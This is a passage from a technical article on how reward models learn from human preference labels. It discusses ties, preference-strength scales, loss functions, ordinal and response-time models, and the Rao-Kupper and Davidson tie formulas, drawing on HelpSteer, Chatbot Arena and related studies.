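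| Form | How the undecided fifth answer | Annotators needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tie option | Tie | 329 |
| Forced choice | 50 to 50 | 411 |
| Forced choice | 55 to 45 for the better side | 325 |
| Forced choice | 60 to 40 for the better side | 263 |

The same reasoning suggests that Lee overstates how many more votes are needed on Chatbot Arena because of ties. Lee took a fairly close model pairing (one at the 10th percentile of win-rate margins) and counted its ties as half-votes instead of dropping them. The margin fell from 0.133 to 0.105, and the number of votes needed rose by about 60%. That calculation assumes half-votes are as noisy as full votes. They are less noisy, so the increase is closer to 27%.

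There is little evidence on how undecided people vote when they have to choose. In the HelpSteer2 preference data, annotators had already rated each response for helpfulness. Among pairs with equal ratings, 45.5% still ended up with a preference for one response. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues take this as a sign that comparisons can distinguish between responses with the same rating.

The 45.5% figure doesn't show that the forced votes reflected quality, because random choices could produce a similar figure. Between three and five annotators judged most pairs, and only the three most similar votes counted. If each annotator picked a response at random and called it "slightly better", the three counted votes would all match 25% of the time with three annotators, 62.5% of the time with four, and every time with five. The rule to prefer the shorter response would also create agreement among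 annotators who had no preference.

Another pattern in the same data suggests that something other than quality decided some of the close votes. Response 2 won about 56% of the time in pairs with a slight overall preference, compared with about 52% in pairs with a stronger preference. A habit of favoring whichever response comes last would have this effect. But the researchers point out that stronger models may have written response 2 more often, and a small quality advantage would also show up most in close votes.

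Forced votes on ties can thus be worse than coin tosses, because a shared habit or a tie-breaking rule pushes them all in the same direction. A reward model trained on the HelpSteer2 labels may learn to favor the shorter of two otherwise equal responses. That may be a good policy, given how often annotators and reward models favor length, but this preference for brevity comes from the guidelines and isn't evidence of what annotators wanted.

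### Some annotators call far more ties than others

A tie option has its own weakness, because people differ in how readily they use it. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists compare Chinese paintings on five criteria, such as composition and coloration. For each criterion, a specialist could choose either painting or a tie. Each specialist made 3,060 judgments, and tie rates ranged from 0% for one person to 25.7%, or nearly 800 ties, for another.

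Specialists who called more ties agreed less with the consensus of their panel. Zhao and colleagues suggest that excessive ties hide real differences in quality. That could be right, but the link would also appear if specialists called ties only when they had no preference. The researchers turned each person's votes into a ranking of the paintings before comparing it with the consensus. A tie gives less information than a win about which painting should rank higher, so a ranking based on many ties will tend to be less accurate. The study also had only 15 specialists, split into three panels that judged different paintings.

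People who often chose a tie may have required a bigger difference before they would name a winner. Laziness doesn't look like the main explanation, because the form made people view each pair for at least 10 seconds, and every specialist's median time was between 21 and 28 seconds.

A tie is good evidence that two responses are very close if the annotator almost never calls one, and weaker evidence if they call one in one of every four pairs. A project could check how readily each annotator calls ties by including a few pairs of identical responses, as the guide to comparison experiments suggests, and some pairs in which one response has an obvious error. Annotators who pick a winner between identical responses are using the tie option too little, and those who call a tie despite the error are using it too much.

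### What draws between language models mean

Public arenas also use ties to rank models. Their rating systems, which come from games such as chess, treat a draw as evidence that the two players are equally strong. In the Elo system, a model rated 200 points above its opponent has an expected score of 0.76, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. With a common update size, the higher-rated model gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 8 for a draw.

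In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on three datasets from Chatbot Arena. One had 106,000 comparisons between 55 text models, another had 24,000 between 13 models that search the web, and the third had 30,000 between 17 models that interpret images. Draws made up roughly 30 to 40% of each dataset.

The researchers replayed the battles in chronological order with four rating systems. Before each battle, the system predicted a win, a loss or a draw from the two models' current ratings, and afterwards it updated the ratings based on the result. The researchers then repeated the process without updating the ratings after draws. The systems still had to predict the draws, so any improvement couldn't come from leaving draws out of the test.

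Skipping the updates improved average accuracy for all four systems. As a check, the researchers skipped the same number at random, which made almost no difference.

| Rating system | Relative change in accuracy, no updates after draws | Relative change, random updates skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | +3.0% | −0.1% |
| Bradley-Terry | +1.1% | −0.1% |
| Glicko-2 | +0.7% | −0.1% |
| TrueSkill | +0.5% | 0.0% |

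These gains are small. On the search dataset, for instance, the Bradley-Terry system's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Any gain is still surprising, because throwing away a third of the results should normally make ratings worse. The ratings also became slightly better at predicting the winner of battles that didn't end in a draw, so the improvement didn't come only from predicting draws more or less often.

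To find what does predict a draw, Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 user queries from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for queries rated 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely for those rated 0 for subjectivity. If 35% of battles normally end in a draw, about 48% would for the very easy queries and 47% for the highly objective ones. Most other ratings made no significant difference, but the most subjective queries produced fewer draws than usual.

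Draws had almost no connection with the gap between the two models' ratings. When the researchers sorted all 106,000 text battles by the size of this gap, draws were about equally common except in the tenth of battles with the widest gaps, where they occurred at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate.

This is good evidence that we can learn little from a draw about whether two *models* are equally capable, but it doesn't show that the two *responses* differed in quality. If a user asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will both say Paris, and the user will sensibly call it a tie. Equally capable models can also write very different poems, one of which the user clearly prefers. The results on easy and objective queries suggest that many draws are true near-ties between responses, and so are more useful for training on preference pairs than for ranking models.

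The study counts "both are bad" votes together with other draws, which may hide part of the pattern. Visitors presumably reject both answers more often when a query is hard. If so, as queries got harder, "tie" votes would fall and "both are bad" votes would rise, and the total could stay much the same across most of the scale. The two risk ratios may also partly reflect the same queries, since a simple factual question is both easy and objective.

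### Why Lee found more ties between close models

Lee's analysis of Chatbot Arena seems to contradict this. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all 34 model pairings and 21.1% across the six most closely matched. Ties became more common as the win-rate margin narrowed, with a correlation of −0.575 between tie rate and margin. With only 34 pairings, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to −0.8.

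Lee's median of 11.4% is far below Tang and colleagues' 30 to 40%. One possible reason is that Lee counted only "tie" votes while Tang and colleagues also counted "both are bad" votes, but neither paper says how it treated "both are bad" votes on Chatbot Arena. If these votes depend mostly on the query, including them would weaken any link between draws and closeness.

The models in Lee's data also differed much more in strength. In Lee's median pairing, the stronger model won 82% of the non-tie votes. In Tang and colleagues' text dataset, the ratings predicted the winner of non-tie battles only about 61% of the time, which suggests that most of those battles were fairly even. A link between ties and closeness in strength is hard to detect if nearly all the models are close.

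A rough calculation shows that a real effect of closeness on the tie rate could be almost invisible among the models in Tang and colleagues' text data. It assumes that people call a tie whenever the difference they perceive is below a fixed threshold, and that their errors follow the logistic distribution of the Bradley-Terry model. If the threshold is set so that 21% of votes between equal models are ties, as in Lee's close pairings, the tie rate falls only to 20% when the stronger model wins 61% of the remaining votes, but to 15% when it wins 82%.

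The measures of closeness also differ. Lee used the observed head-to-head results for each pair of models, whereas Tang and colleagues used ratings, which summarize each model's results against every opponent. Two models can have similar ratings even though one usually beats the other. Lee also averaged over hundreds of votes per pair, which removes most of the variation between queries. These averages can therefore follow closeness fairly well even if the query largely determines whether any single vote is a tie.

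The findings are therefore compatible. Ties become rarer when one model is much stronger, but between models of similar strength the query probably matters more. A proper test would count "tie" and "both are bad" separately in one dataset, and estimate the effects of the models' closeness and the query's difficulty together.

Neither study can show whether other people would also have called these pairs ties, because Arena visitors rarely vote on the same prompt. Nearly everyone might find a pair equal when one visitor calls it a tie, or others might strongly disagree about which response is better. Researchers could check this with MultiPref, which has four votes per pair. If one annotator calls a tie and the other three usually do the same or choose a slight preference, a single tie label is good evidence of a near-tie. If the other three often have strong and opposing preferences, a tie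 may mean that the annotator was torn.

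## What do preference-strength scales measure, and do they help?

In the invented example with ten annotators, a preference-strength scale separated the boiling water pair from the wedding diet pair. Real strength labels are harder to interpret, because "much better" can mean several things and some annotators choose it more readily than others.

### How projects define the levels

Annotators for Llama 2, a language model Meta released in 2023, rated how strongly they preferred one response over another on a four-level scale. The lowest level, "negligibly better / unsure", covers both annotators who are sure the difference is tiny and those who don't know which response is better.

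NVIDIA's two preference datasets have three levels for each response, and their guidelines define them in detail.

| Label | *HelpSteer2-Preference* | *HelpSteer3-Preference* |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | The difference is minor or a matter of personal preference | The same, and overall ratings differ by at most 1 |
| Better | One response is clearly better, though the other may still be acceptable | Overall ratings differ by 1 or 2 |
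| Much better | The difference is significant, for example if only one response is correct | Overall ratings differ by at least 2 |

The overall ratings run from 1 to 5, and under the later guidelines annotators should use the difference between them to decide how strong a preference to record. This gives the labels a firmer basis, but the levels still overlap. A difference of 1 allows "slightly better" or "better", and a difference of 2 allows "better" or "much better".

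The worked examples in *HelpSteer2-Preference* show how much the guidelines leave to annotators' judgment. The example for "better" compares two short paragraphs on the benefits of renewable energy. According to the accompanying explanation, the responses take slightly different angles, and one "could" be considered better because it says more about the transition. Many annotators would surely call that difference slight. In the example for "much better", the user wants a list marked with lower-case letters, and the losing response uses capitals and makes false claims about respiration. The guidelines allow "much better" whenever one response follows all the instructions and the other does not, so the capitals alone could justify that rating, even if the user would hardly notice them.

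In the guidelines, "slightly better" covers both near-ties and differences of taste. Their example is a pair of correct explanations of photosynthesis, one long and carefully formatted, the other much shorter. The guidelines rate the long one slightly better for its style, formatting and extra facts. An annotator who can't stand long answers might strongly prefer the short one, but the guidelines require personal preferences to be recorded as slight. The resulting data therefore can't show how strongly people feel about style.

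Some of these labels also record a preference where the annotator saw a tie. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues asked annotators to justify their choices in writing, and a few wrote that the two responses were equal, although they had been required to pick one.

### Size, confidence and importance

A strong label can indicate a large quality gap, high annotator confidence or an important difference. These often occur together, but not always.

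Suppose two responses give the same advice about a medicine, except that one says 5 mg and the other 50 mg. The difference could kill someone. A nurse would be confident and call the correct response much better. A layperson who doesn't know the dose might call it slightly better, meaning only that they are unsure. If two responses differ only by an extra comma in one of them, an editor could be completely confident that the other is better and still think the difference trivial.

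The Bradley-Terry model can't represent a preference that is unanimous but slight. It uses one number, the reward margin, for both the size of the difference between two responses and the chance that annotators agree. If every editor rejects a response because of an extra comma, the fitted margin has to be large, just as it would if they all rejected one for giving a wrong dose. A strength scale could correct this by recording that the difference is small, but only if annotators understand that they are rating its size. If they rate their confidence instead, the strength label largely repeats information already in the votes.

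Importance depends on the user as well as the responses. The annotators who chose a chips recipe may have felt strongly that their choice was right, but a wrong guess would do the user very little harm. In the diet example, it could damage the user's health. A developer who wants to know about consequences should ask a separate question, such as how much the rejected response would harm the user.

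### What strength labels show about agreement

The strength labels in *HelpSteer2-Preference* closely match the ratings the same annotators gave. The correlation between preference and the difference in helpfulness is 0.90. The rating difference is 1 for 58.0% of slight preferences and 3 or 4 for 93.4% of strong ones.

This suggests that annotators mostly used the scale to report the size of the gap. But they rated both responses immediately before comparing them, so some may have picked a strength to match their ratings. A better test would have one group rate the responses and another compare them.

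Agreement between annotators was much weaker, with a weighted kappa of 0.489 before any filtering. Zhang and colleagues obtained a somewhat lower kappa of 0.389 from rating differences in HelpSteer2, though the scales are not the same. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues then kept the three most similar votes on each pair and dropped pairs where even those three were more than 2 points apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Also dropping pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. Wang, Zeng and colleagues report 0.890 for *HelpSteer3-Preference* after similar filtering.

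The filtered figures are a poor measure of how well people agree, because the filter selects for agreement. Votes run from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), with no zero. Three votes that disagree on the winner can be within 2 points of each other only if all of them are slight (−1 or 1), and then their average rounds to zero. The two rules together therefore remove every pair on which the counted annotators chose different winners.

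Two examples show what happens when votes are more sharply divided.

| Votes | The three most similar | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | Spread of 4, so the pair is removed |
| −3, −3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | "Response 2 is much better" |

In the last row, which is the most worrying, two of the five annotators thought response 1 was much better, but the final label favors response 2 at maximum strength. A strong label in this dataset can therefore come from a pair on which people sharply disagreed. Finding out how often this happened requires the individual votes.

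Slight preferences make up about 43% of the pairs that remain for training. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues assert that annotators make more errors on these pairs. This is plausible, since people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their slight preferences less reliably. But neither NVIDIA paper measures errors or reward-model accuracy at each level of strength, which would help test the scale. If a reward model were right on 55% of slight preferences and 90% of strong ones, the scale would clearly be capturing a real difference between pairs, but the low accuracy on slight preferences could come from either annotator error or differences of taste.

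### Two ways to put strength into the loss

Developers have two main ways to train on strength labels. Let $\Delta$ be the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, and let $m$ be 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The *margin loss*, which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trace to Llama 2, subtracts $m$ from the reward margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$$

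The *scaled loss*, which they introduce themselves, multiplies the ordinary loss by $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

The margin loss makes the model separate the responses further when the preference is strong. The scaled loss instead gives the pair more weight, as if a "much better" pair appeared three times in the data. When $m = 1$, the scaled loss is the same as the ordinary loss.

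| Reward margin $\Delta$ | Ordinary loss | Margin loss, slightly better | Margin loss, much better | Scaled loss, much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 2.13 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 4.02 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

If the model already scores the chosen response 1 point higher and the annotator called it much better, the margin loss is still 2.13, while the scaled loss is 0.94. If the model instead scores the rejected response 3 points higher, the scaled loss is larger. The scaled loss therefore concentrates on serious mistakes, whereas the margin loss also gives substantial weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly.

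Wang, Bukharin and colleagues worry that a high margin loss on a correctly ranked pair could push the model away from the right answer. This can't happen on the pair itself, because the loss always falls as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Any harm would have to come from effects on other pairs.

#### What the two losses do with a divided vote

The choice of loss matters more if developers train on every annotator's label instead of one combined label. Suppose seven of ten annotators call A much better and three call B much better. The ordinary loss is lowest at a reward margin of 0.85, which matches the 70% vote. The scaled loss gives the same answer, since every vote has the same weight. Because the annotators on both sides reported strong preferences, the margin loss is lowest at about 3.3, which under the Bradley-Terry model would mean that 96% of people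 prefer A.

If six annotators slightly prefer A and four think B is much better, the ordinary loss and the margin loss both give A a lead of about 0.4. The scaled loss gives each vote for A a weight of 1 and each vote for B a weight of 3, so B leads by $\log(12/6)$, or about 0.69. Similarly, in the earlier coffee example, a majority vote favored the more cheerful answer without accounting for how badly it would serve people with hypertension. With the scaled loss, the minority's stronger preference would determine the result.

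That is an improvement if the four annotators chose strong labels because they noticed a real danger, but not if they simply tend to use strong words, because their votes would then count three times as much for no good reason.

Neither loss helps when equally strong votes split evenly. The wedding diet pair still gets a reward margin of zero, like the boiling water pair.

### Which loss works better

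Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared the losses by training reward models on the same 6,766 pairs and testing them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model should score the better of two responses higher. Some of the models started from Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model, and the others from a model the team had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, which scored 93.0% without further training.

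| Loss | Started from Llama 3.1 70B | Started from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The scaled loss performed best from both starting points and was the only loss that improved on the ratings model. From the first starting point, the margin loss matched the ordinary loss because a gain of about 4 points on safety tasks offset lower scores elsewhere, mainly on reasoning.

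These differences are small. The researchers tried three learning rates for each method, tested several saved versions of each model and reported the one with the best RewardBench score. Selecting and scoring models on the same test tends to inflate every method's score, and a gap of about one point could be partly luck. The result is more believable because it was consistent across both starting points. Wang, Zeng and colleagues later used the scaled loss for HelpSteer3, but they cite the earlier comparison instead of repeating it.

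The choice of loss made almost no difference with DPO. Models trained with the ordinary, margin and scaled versions of the loss scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, an automated test using difficult user requests, with a margin of error of nearly 3 points. On AlpacaEval 2, another automated test, they scored 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0, and these differences were also well within the margin of error.

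The gain on RewardBench, even if real, doesn't show that annotators measured strength accurately. The model may have improved mainly because the scaled loss gives less relative weight to slight preferences, some of which come from the rule to prefer the shorter of two tied responses. Comparing the scaled loss with training on only the "better" and "much better" pairs would help to separate these two explanations.

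### Discarding weak preferences

Discarding weak preferences is simpler than weighting them, and is equivalent to giving them a weight of zero in the scaled loss. Meta discarded them when it trained Llama 3 with DPO.

Dropping pairs with weak labels removes many labels that are close to random, but it also discards a lot of data. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, it would remove about 43% of the training pairs, and the model would learn about small differences only indirectly, from pairs where the difference is large. Wu's experiment with reversed labels also showed that weak labels carry some information.

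Discarding slight preferences also removes both near-ties and differences of taste. Losing a near-tie, such as one between two sentences about boiling water, is harmless. But if annotators record a preference for short answers as slight, as the NVIDIA guidelines require, a developer who discards slight preferences loses most of the direct evidence about length. The model will then learn about length from pairs in which one response is also more accurate or more complete, and those responses are often longer.

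Discarding pairs that divided annotators, a related practice, seemed to help in NVIDIA's experiments. When Wang, Bukharin and colleagues put back the 10% of pairs with widely spread votes, the best reward model's RewardBench score fell from 93.7% to 92.7%. When they also averaged all the votes instead of the three most similar, it fell to 92.3%. But RewardBench favors this kind of filtering because each of its tasks has one designated winner, so a model can't gain points by recognizing that people disagree.

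### Annotators who use the scale differently

The main objection to strength scales is that one annotator's "much better" is another's "slightly better". Comparisons are popular partly because they avoid this problem by asking annotators only which response is better, and adding three levels of strength brings the problem back.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, labels for general, science and programming pairs cluster around "better" on each side of the scale, with fewer in the middle, while labels for multilingual pairs cluster around zero. A different company managed the multilingual annotators, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that it may have trained them to give milder judgments. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the responses were closer in quality.

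Neither explanation is enough on its own. The company that managed the first three groups had also managed the annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, whose labels cluster around zero. The programming prompts came from the same collection of shared ChatGPT conversations as the multilingual ones, but the two sets of labels look quite different. The instructions, the models that wrote the responses and the annotators' habits could all have contributed.

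The scaled loss gives the multilingual pairs less weight, which is appropriate if the responses really were closer in quality but not if the annotators were just more reserved. Training on all four groups together produced a reward model that did worse on two benchmarks than either a multilingual model or one trained on the other three groups. The researchers attribute this to how strongly each group's data led the model to favor long responses. Differences in how the groups used the strength scale may also have contributed.

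In the Chinese painting study, the same 15 specialists both rated and compared the same works. Zhao and colleagues turned each specialist's answers into a ranking and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting category and criterion. The researchers attribute the gap to differences in how people use a rating scale. But a ranking ignores whether someone is generous or harsh, so a specialist who gave every painting one point less would have the same ranking. Some of the gap probably arises because there were only five possible ratings for 50 paintings, so many of them tied. The study supports comparisons over ratings, but it doesn't show that differences in severity are the reason.

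#### Calibration

One remedy is to learn how each annotator uses the scale. Zhao and colleagues used paintings on which the specialists' ratings agreed closely as fixed points, or *anchors*. They ordered the other paintings using the comparisons and used the anchors to assign a score to each position. With anchors, two methods of computing scores differed by an average of 0.157 points on the 1-to-5 scale, compared with 0.282 without them. Some of this convergence was inevitable because both methods were pulled towards the same anchors, but the idea transfers easily to AI responses.

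A project could give every annotator the same 30 pairs, some with trivial differences and others with serious ones. If one annotator says "much better" for 20 of them and another for 5, the project can adjust their labels on other pairs. Without shared pairs, their overall rates may differ only because one annotator received easier comparisons. The adjustment also has to preserve real differences of opinion. An annotator may call every safe response "much better" because they care about safety, and rescaling their labels would reduce the weight of that concern.

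#### Ordinal models

The margin and scaled losses both assume that the steps between levels are equal, with "much better" worth exactly three times "slightly better". *Ordinal models* assume only that the levels come in order and learn from the data where one ends and the next begins. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) applies this to reward models trained on the HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 labels. In such a model, the chance that an annotator's label is at level $k$ or higher is

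$$P(\text{label} \ge k) = \sigma(r_A - r_B - \zeta_k)$$

where $\zeta_k$ is the threshold for that level. Training adjusts the thresholds and the rewards together.

Suppose the thresholds for "A is slightly better", "better" and "much better" are 0.5, 1.5 and 3. At a reward margin of 1, the chances of the three labels are about 24%, 26% and 12%, and the rest goes to no preference or to B. The probability of "slightly better" peaks at a margin of 1, halfway between its two thresholds. Under this model, the label is therefore evidence both that A wins and that the gap is small. This is an advantage over the margin and scaled losses, which keep falling as the gap grows even when the annotator said it was slight.

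One version in the paper makes the thresholds symmetric between the two responses, and another learns them separately. Learning them separately could account for an annotator habit such as calling the second response slightly better too often. Neither version accounts for differences between annotators if they all share one set of thresholds. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026), a paper on decision analysis, fits thresholds to a single person, who expresses the strength of a preference as a number of cards. Its model allows for that person misjudging the strength and even naming the wrong winner. Fitting such a model to each annotator in a large project would require enough labels per person to estimate the extra parameters.

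An ordinal model with one reward margin per pair still assigns a margin of zero to the wedding diet pair, but the fit would be poor. With the thresholds above, a zero margin gives each "much better" label a chance of only about 5%, whereas eight of the ten annotators chose one of those labels. A zero margin fits the boiling water pair well.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses ordered levels in the reward model's output rather than in the preference labels. The model learns from ordinary chosen and rejected labels, but it gives each response a probability for every rating on a scale instead of a single score. The chance that response A beats response B is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. In principle, a wide spread of ratings could indicate uncertainty, and two separate peaks could indicate disagreement.

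The researchers also tried adding labels that marked responses as good, normal or bad, to tie the ratings to absolute quality. Across four model sizes, the labels changed average accuracy on four benchmarks by −0.3 to +0.7 points. They did little to help the model pick the preferred response, though they may still make the ratings easier to interpret.

### Response time as a measure of strength

The time annotators take to choose also gives some information about how strong their preferences are. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) cites psychological research in which stronger preferences lead to faster choices. Measuring response time doesn't require annotators to interpret words such as "slightly", so it avoids one source of disagreement about the scale.

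The usual explanation is the *drift-diffusion model*. An annotator gathers evidence that wavers between the two responses but drifts towards the better one, and decides when the balance reaches a fixed boundary. A bigger difference in quality makes the drift faster. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) sets the drift equal to the reward margin and places the boundaries at −½ and ½. With those settings, the chance of choosing A is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula, and the average decision time is

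$$\bar t = \frac{\tanh(\Delta/2)}{2\Delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is now $r_A - r_B$. The table shows how votes and times change with the margin.

| Reward margin | Chance of choosing A | Average decision time, relative to an exact tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 3 | 95% | 60% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 33% |

Between margins of 0 and 1, the share of votes for A changes a lot, but response time barely falls. Between 3 and 6, nearly everyone votes for A, but response time falls by almost half. Response time is therefore good for measuring how strong a clear preference is, but poor for ranking near-ties.

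Consistent with this pattern, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) prove in *Preference Learning with Response Time* that when rewards are a linear function of the response's features, the error of ordinary preference learning can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards. Adding response times reduces this to polynomial growth. The formula shows why. At a margin of 6, about one vote in 400 goes to the worse response, and at a margin of 8, about one in 3,000. Telling these margins apart from votes alone takes thousands of judgments, but the average decision time differs by about a quarter. Their method also limits the effect of errors in estimating the average time for each question.

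Response time could also help interpret divided votes. Suppose half the annotators favor A by 3 and the other half favor B by 3. The vote is even, but under the model they decide in about 60% of the time they would need for a near-tie. A quick, even split would suggest two groups with opposite preferences, while a slow one would suggest that most people found the choice hard. Response time would not show why they found it hard, since someone torn between the two wedding diets might take as long as someone searching for a difference between two equal responses.

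Annotators can also violate the model's assumptions. For example, an annotator who sees at once that two sentences about boiling water mean the same thing may click either one immediately. *ResponseRank* (2025) acknowledges complications in the link between response time and preference strength, and uses time as a signal of strength without trying to model the full distribution of response times.

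Reading time is probably the biggest obstacle to using decision time to measure preference strength for language models. Sawarni and colleagues tested their method on preferences between images, which people can take in at a glance. Two responses of 300 words each take about two and a half minutes to read at 240 words per minute. If deciding takes 5 seconds for a near-tie and 3 for a clear preference, that difference is easily lost among variations in reading speed, pauses to check facts and breaks. A project could start timing only after annotators say they have finished reading, but many will have decided by then.

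## How can a model learn from tied pairs?

When an annotator calls two responses a tie, the developer has no winner to train on. The developer can drop the pair, pick a winner anyway, count the pair as half a win for each response, or treat a tie as a third outcome that the reward model predicts. The choice also changes the reward margin on pairs that only some annotators call a tie.

### Four treatments of a tie

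Developers who train with DPO usually drop close pairs. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2 as examples. Qwen2's developers sampled several responses to each prompt and kept only the ones that a reward model scored highest and lowest. Dropping close pairs gives DPO clear winners, but the developer may have paid for many of the discarded judgments. The training data also contains no pairs whose correct margin is zero, so nothing in it stops the model from scoring two equally good responses far apart.

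Forced choice picks a winner anyway, so an undecided annotator's guess counts as a full win.

A half-and-half label splits the credit. With $\Delta = r_A - r_B$, the loss on a tied pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{half}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

With a half-and-half label, the loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two responses score the same. It rises to 0.81 when their scores differ by 1 and to 1.55 when they differ by 3, whichever response is ahead. If undecided annotators who must pick a winner choose at random with equal odds, their labels produce the same loss on average, so the half-and-half label gives the same training signal with less noise.

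People who rank language models often use the same rule, counting a tie as half a win for each side. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods that do this. It compares 20 models on competition mathematics, where a tie meant that both models solved a problem or both failed. With 80 attempts at every problem, most of the 72 methods tested put the models in nearly the same order. But a reward model has to estimate the size of the gaps between responses as well as their order.

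The fourth treatment has the model predict the chance of a win for A, a win for B and a tie. Training maximizes the probability the model gives to the annotators' answers. This requires a formula for the chance of a tie, and statisticians worked out two such formulas decades ago.

### Two formulas for the chance of a tie

In 1967, Rao and Kupper started from the limits of perception. They kept the Bradley-Terry assumption that an annotator perceives the true margin plus a random error, but added a threshold $\alpha$. The annotator votes for A only if the perceived difference is above $\alpha$, votes for B only if it is below $-\alpha$, and calls anything in between a tie. With the usual logistic error,

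$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\Delta - \alpha), \qquad P(B \succ A) = \sigma(-\Delta - \alpha)$$

and ties take up the rest. Papers usually write the model with a tie parameter $\nu = e^{\alpha}$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \nu e^{r_B}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2 - 1)\,e^{r_A} e^{r_B}}{(e^{r_A} + \nu e^{r_B})(e^{r_B} + \nu e^{r_A})}$$

When $\nu = 1$, the threshold is zero and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. Two equal responses tie with probability $(\nu-1)/(\nu+1)$, which is one half at $\nu = 3$ and two thirds at $\nu = 5$.

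Davidson, in 1970, started from a rule about choice. Luce's *choice axiom* holds that the odds between two options shouldn't depend on what else is on offer. Applied to annotation, a new tie button may take votes from both responses, but the ratio of A's votes to B's has to stay at $e^{\Delta}$. Davidson also wanted the chance of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning chances, which is the square root of their product. The three chances are then in the proportions $e^{r_A}$, $e^{r_B}$ and $2\nu e^{(r_A+r_B)/2}$, in the form that Chen and colleagues use. Dividing by their sum gives

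$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B} + 2\nu e^{(r_A+r_B)/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu e^{(r_A+r_B)/2}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B} + 2\nu e^{(r_A+r_B)/2}}$$

The model reduces to Bradley-Terry when $\nu = 0$, and equally good responses tie half the time when $\nu = 1$. The table compares Rao-Kupper with parameter 3 to Davidson with parameter 1.

| Reward margin | Rao-Kupper: A wins | Tie | B wins | Davidson: A wins | Tie | B wins |
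|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.415 | 0.109 | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.143 |
| 3 | 0.870 | 0.114 | 0.016 | 0.668 | 0.298 | 0.033 |

The models predict the same chance of a tie when the responses are equal, but their predictions diverge as the gap between the responses grows. At a margin of 3, the Davidson model still predicts a 30% chance of a tie.

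The two models also differ in how ties reduce each response's votes. Under forced choice, a margin of 1 gives A 73% of the vote and B 27%. In the Davidson model, both responses lose 47% of their votes to ties. In the Rao-Kupper model, A loses 35% and B loses 59%. The Rao-Kupper pattern seems more realistic, because many people who vote for the weaker response under forced choice presumably prefer it only slightly. Fang and colleagues note that critics of the choice axiom make a related complaint, the red bus–blue bus problem. If a town with red buses adds an identical line of blue buses, the axiom implies that the new line takes the same proportion of passengers from cars as from red buses, when nearly all of them should come from the red buses. A project could find out which pattern fits its own annotators by collecting forced choices and three-way answers on the same pairs.

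When its parameter is 1, the Davidson formula also describes two people who vote independently, each following the Bradley-Terry model at half the true margin, with disagreement counted as a tie. At a margin of 1, each picks A with probability $\sigma(0.5)$, or 0.62. Both pick A 39% of the time and they disagree 47% of the time, as in the table. The formula therefore fits ties equally well whether they come from one undecided annotator or from two decided annotators who disagree.

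### What each treatment does to the margin

Liu and colleagues worked out what happens when annotators can't report a tie. They assume that annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model, that anyone who would have called a tie chooses by a fair coin toss, and that a developer then fits the ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the votes.

At a true margin of 1 and a tie parameter of 3, A gets its own 47.5% of the vote plus half of the 41.5% that would have been ties. That makes 68.3%, and the Bradley-Terry margin for a 68.3% share is about 0.77. In general, the learned margin is

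$$\hat\Delta = \Delta + \log\frac{2\nu + (1+\nu^2)e^{-\Delta}}{1+\nu^2+2\nu e^{-\Delta}}$$

The second term always has the opposite sign to $\Delta$, so the margin shrinks towards zero, but the better response still ranks higher. The loss can't exceed $\log\frac{1+\nu^2}{2\nu}$, which is 0.51 when $\nu = 3$.

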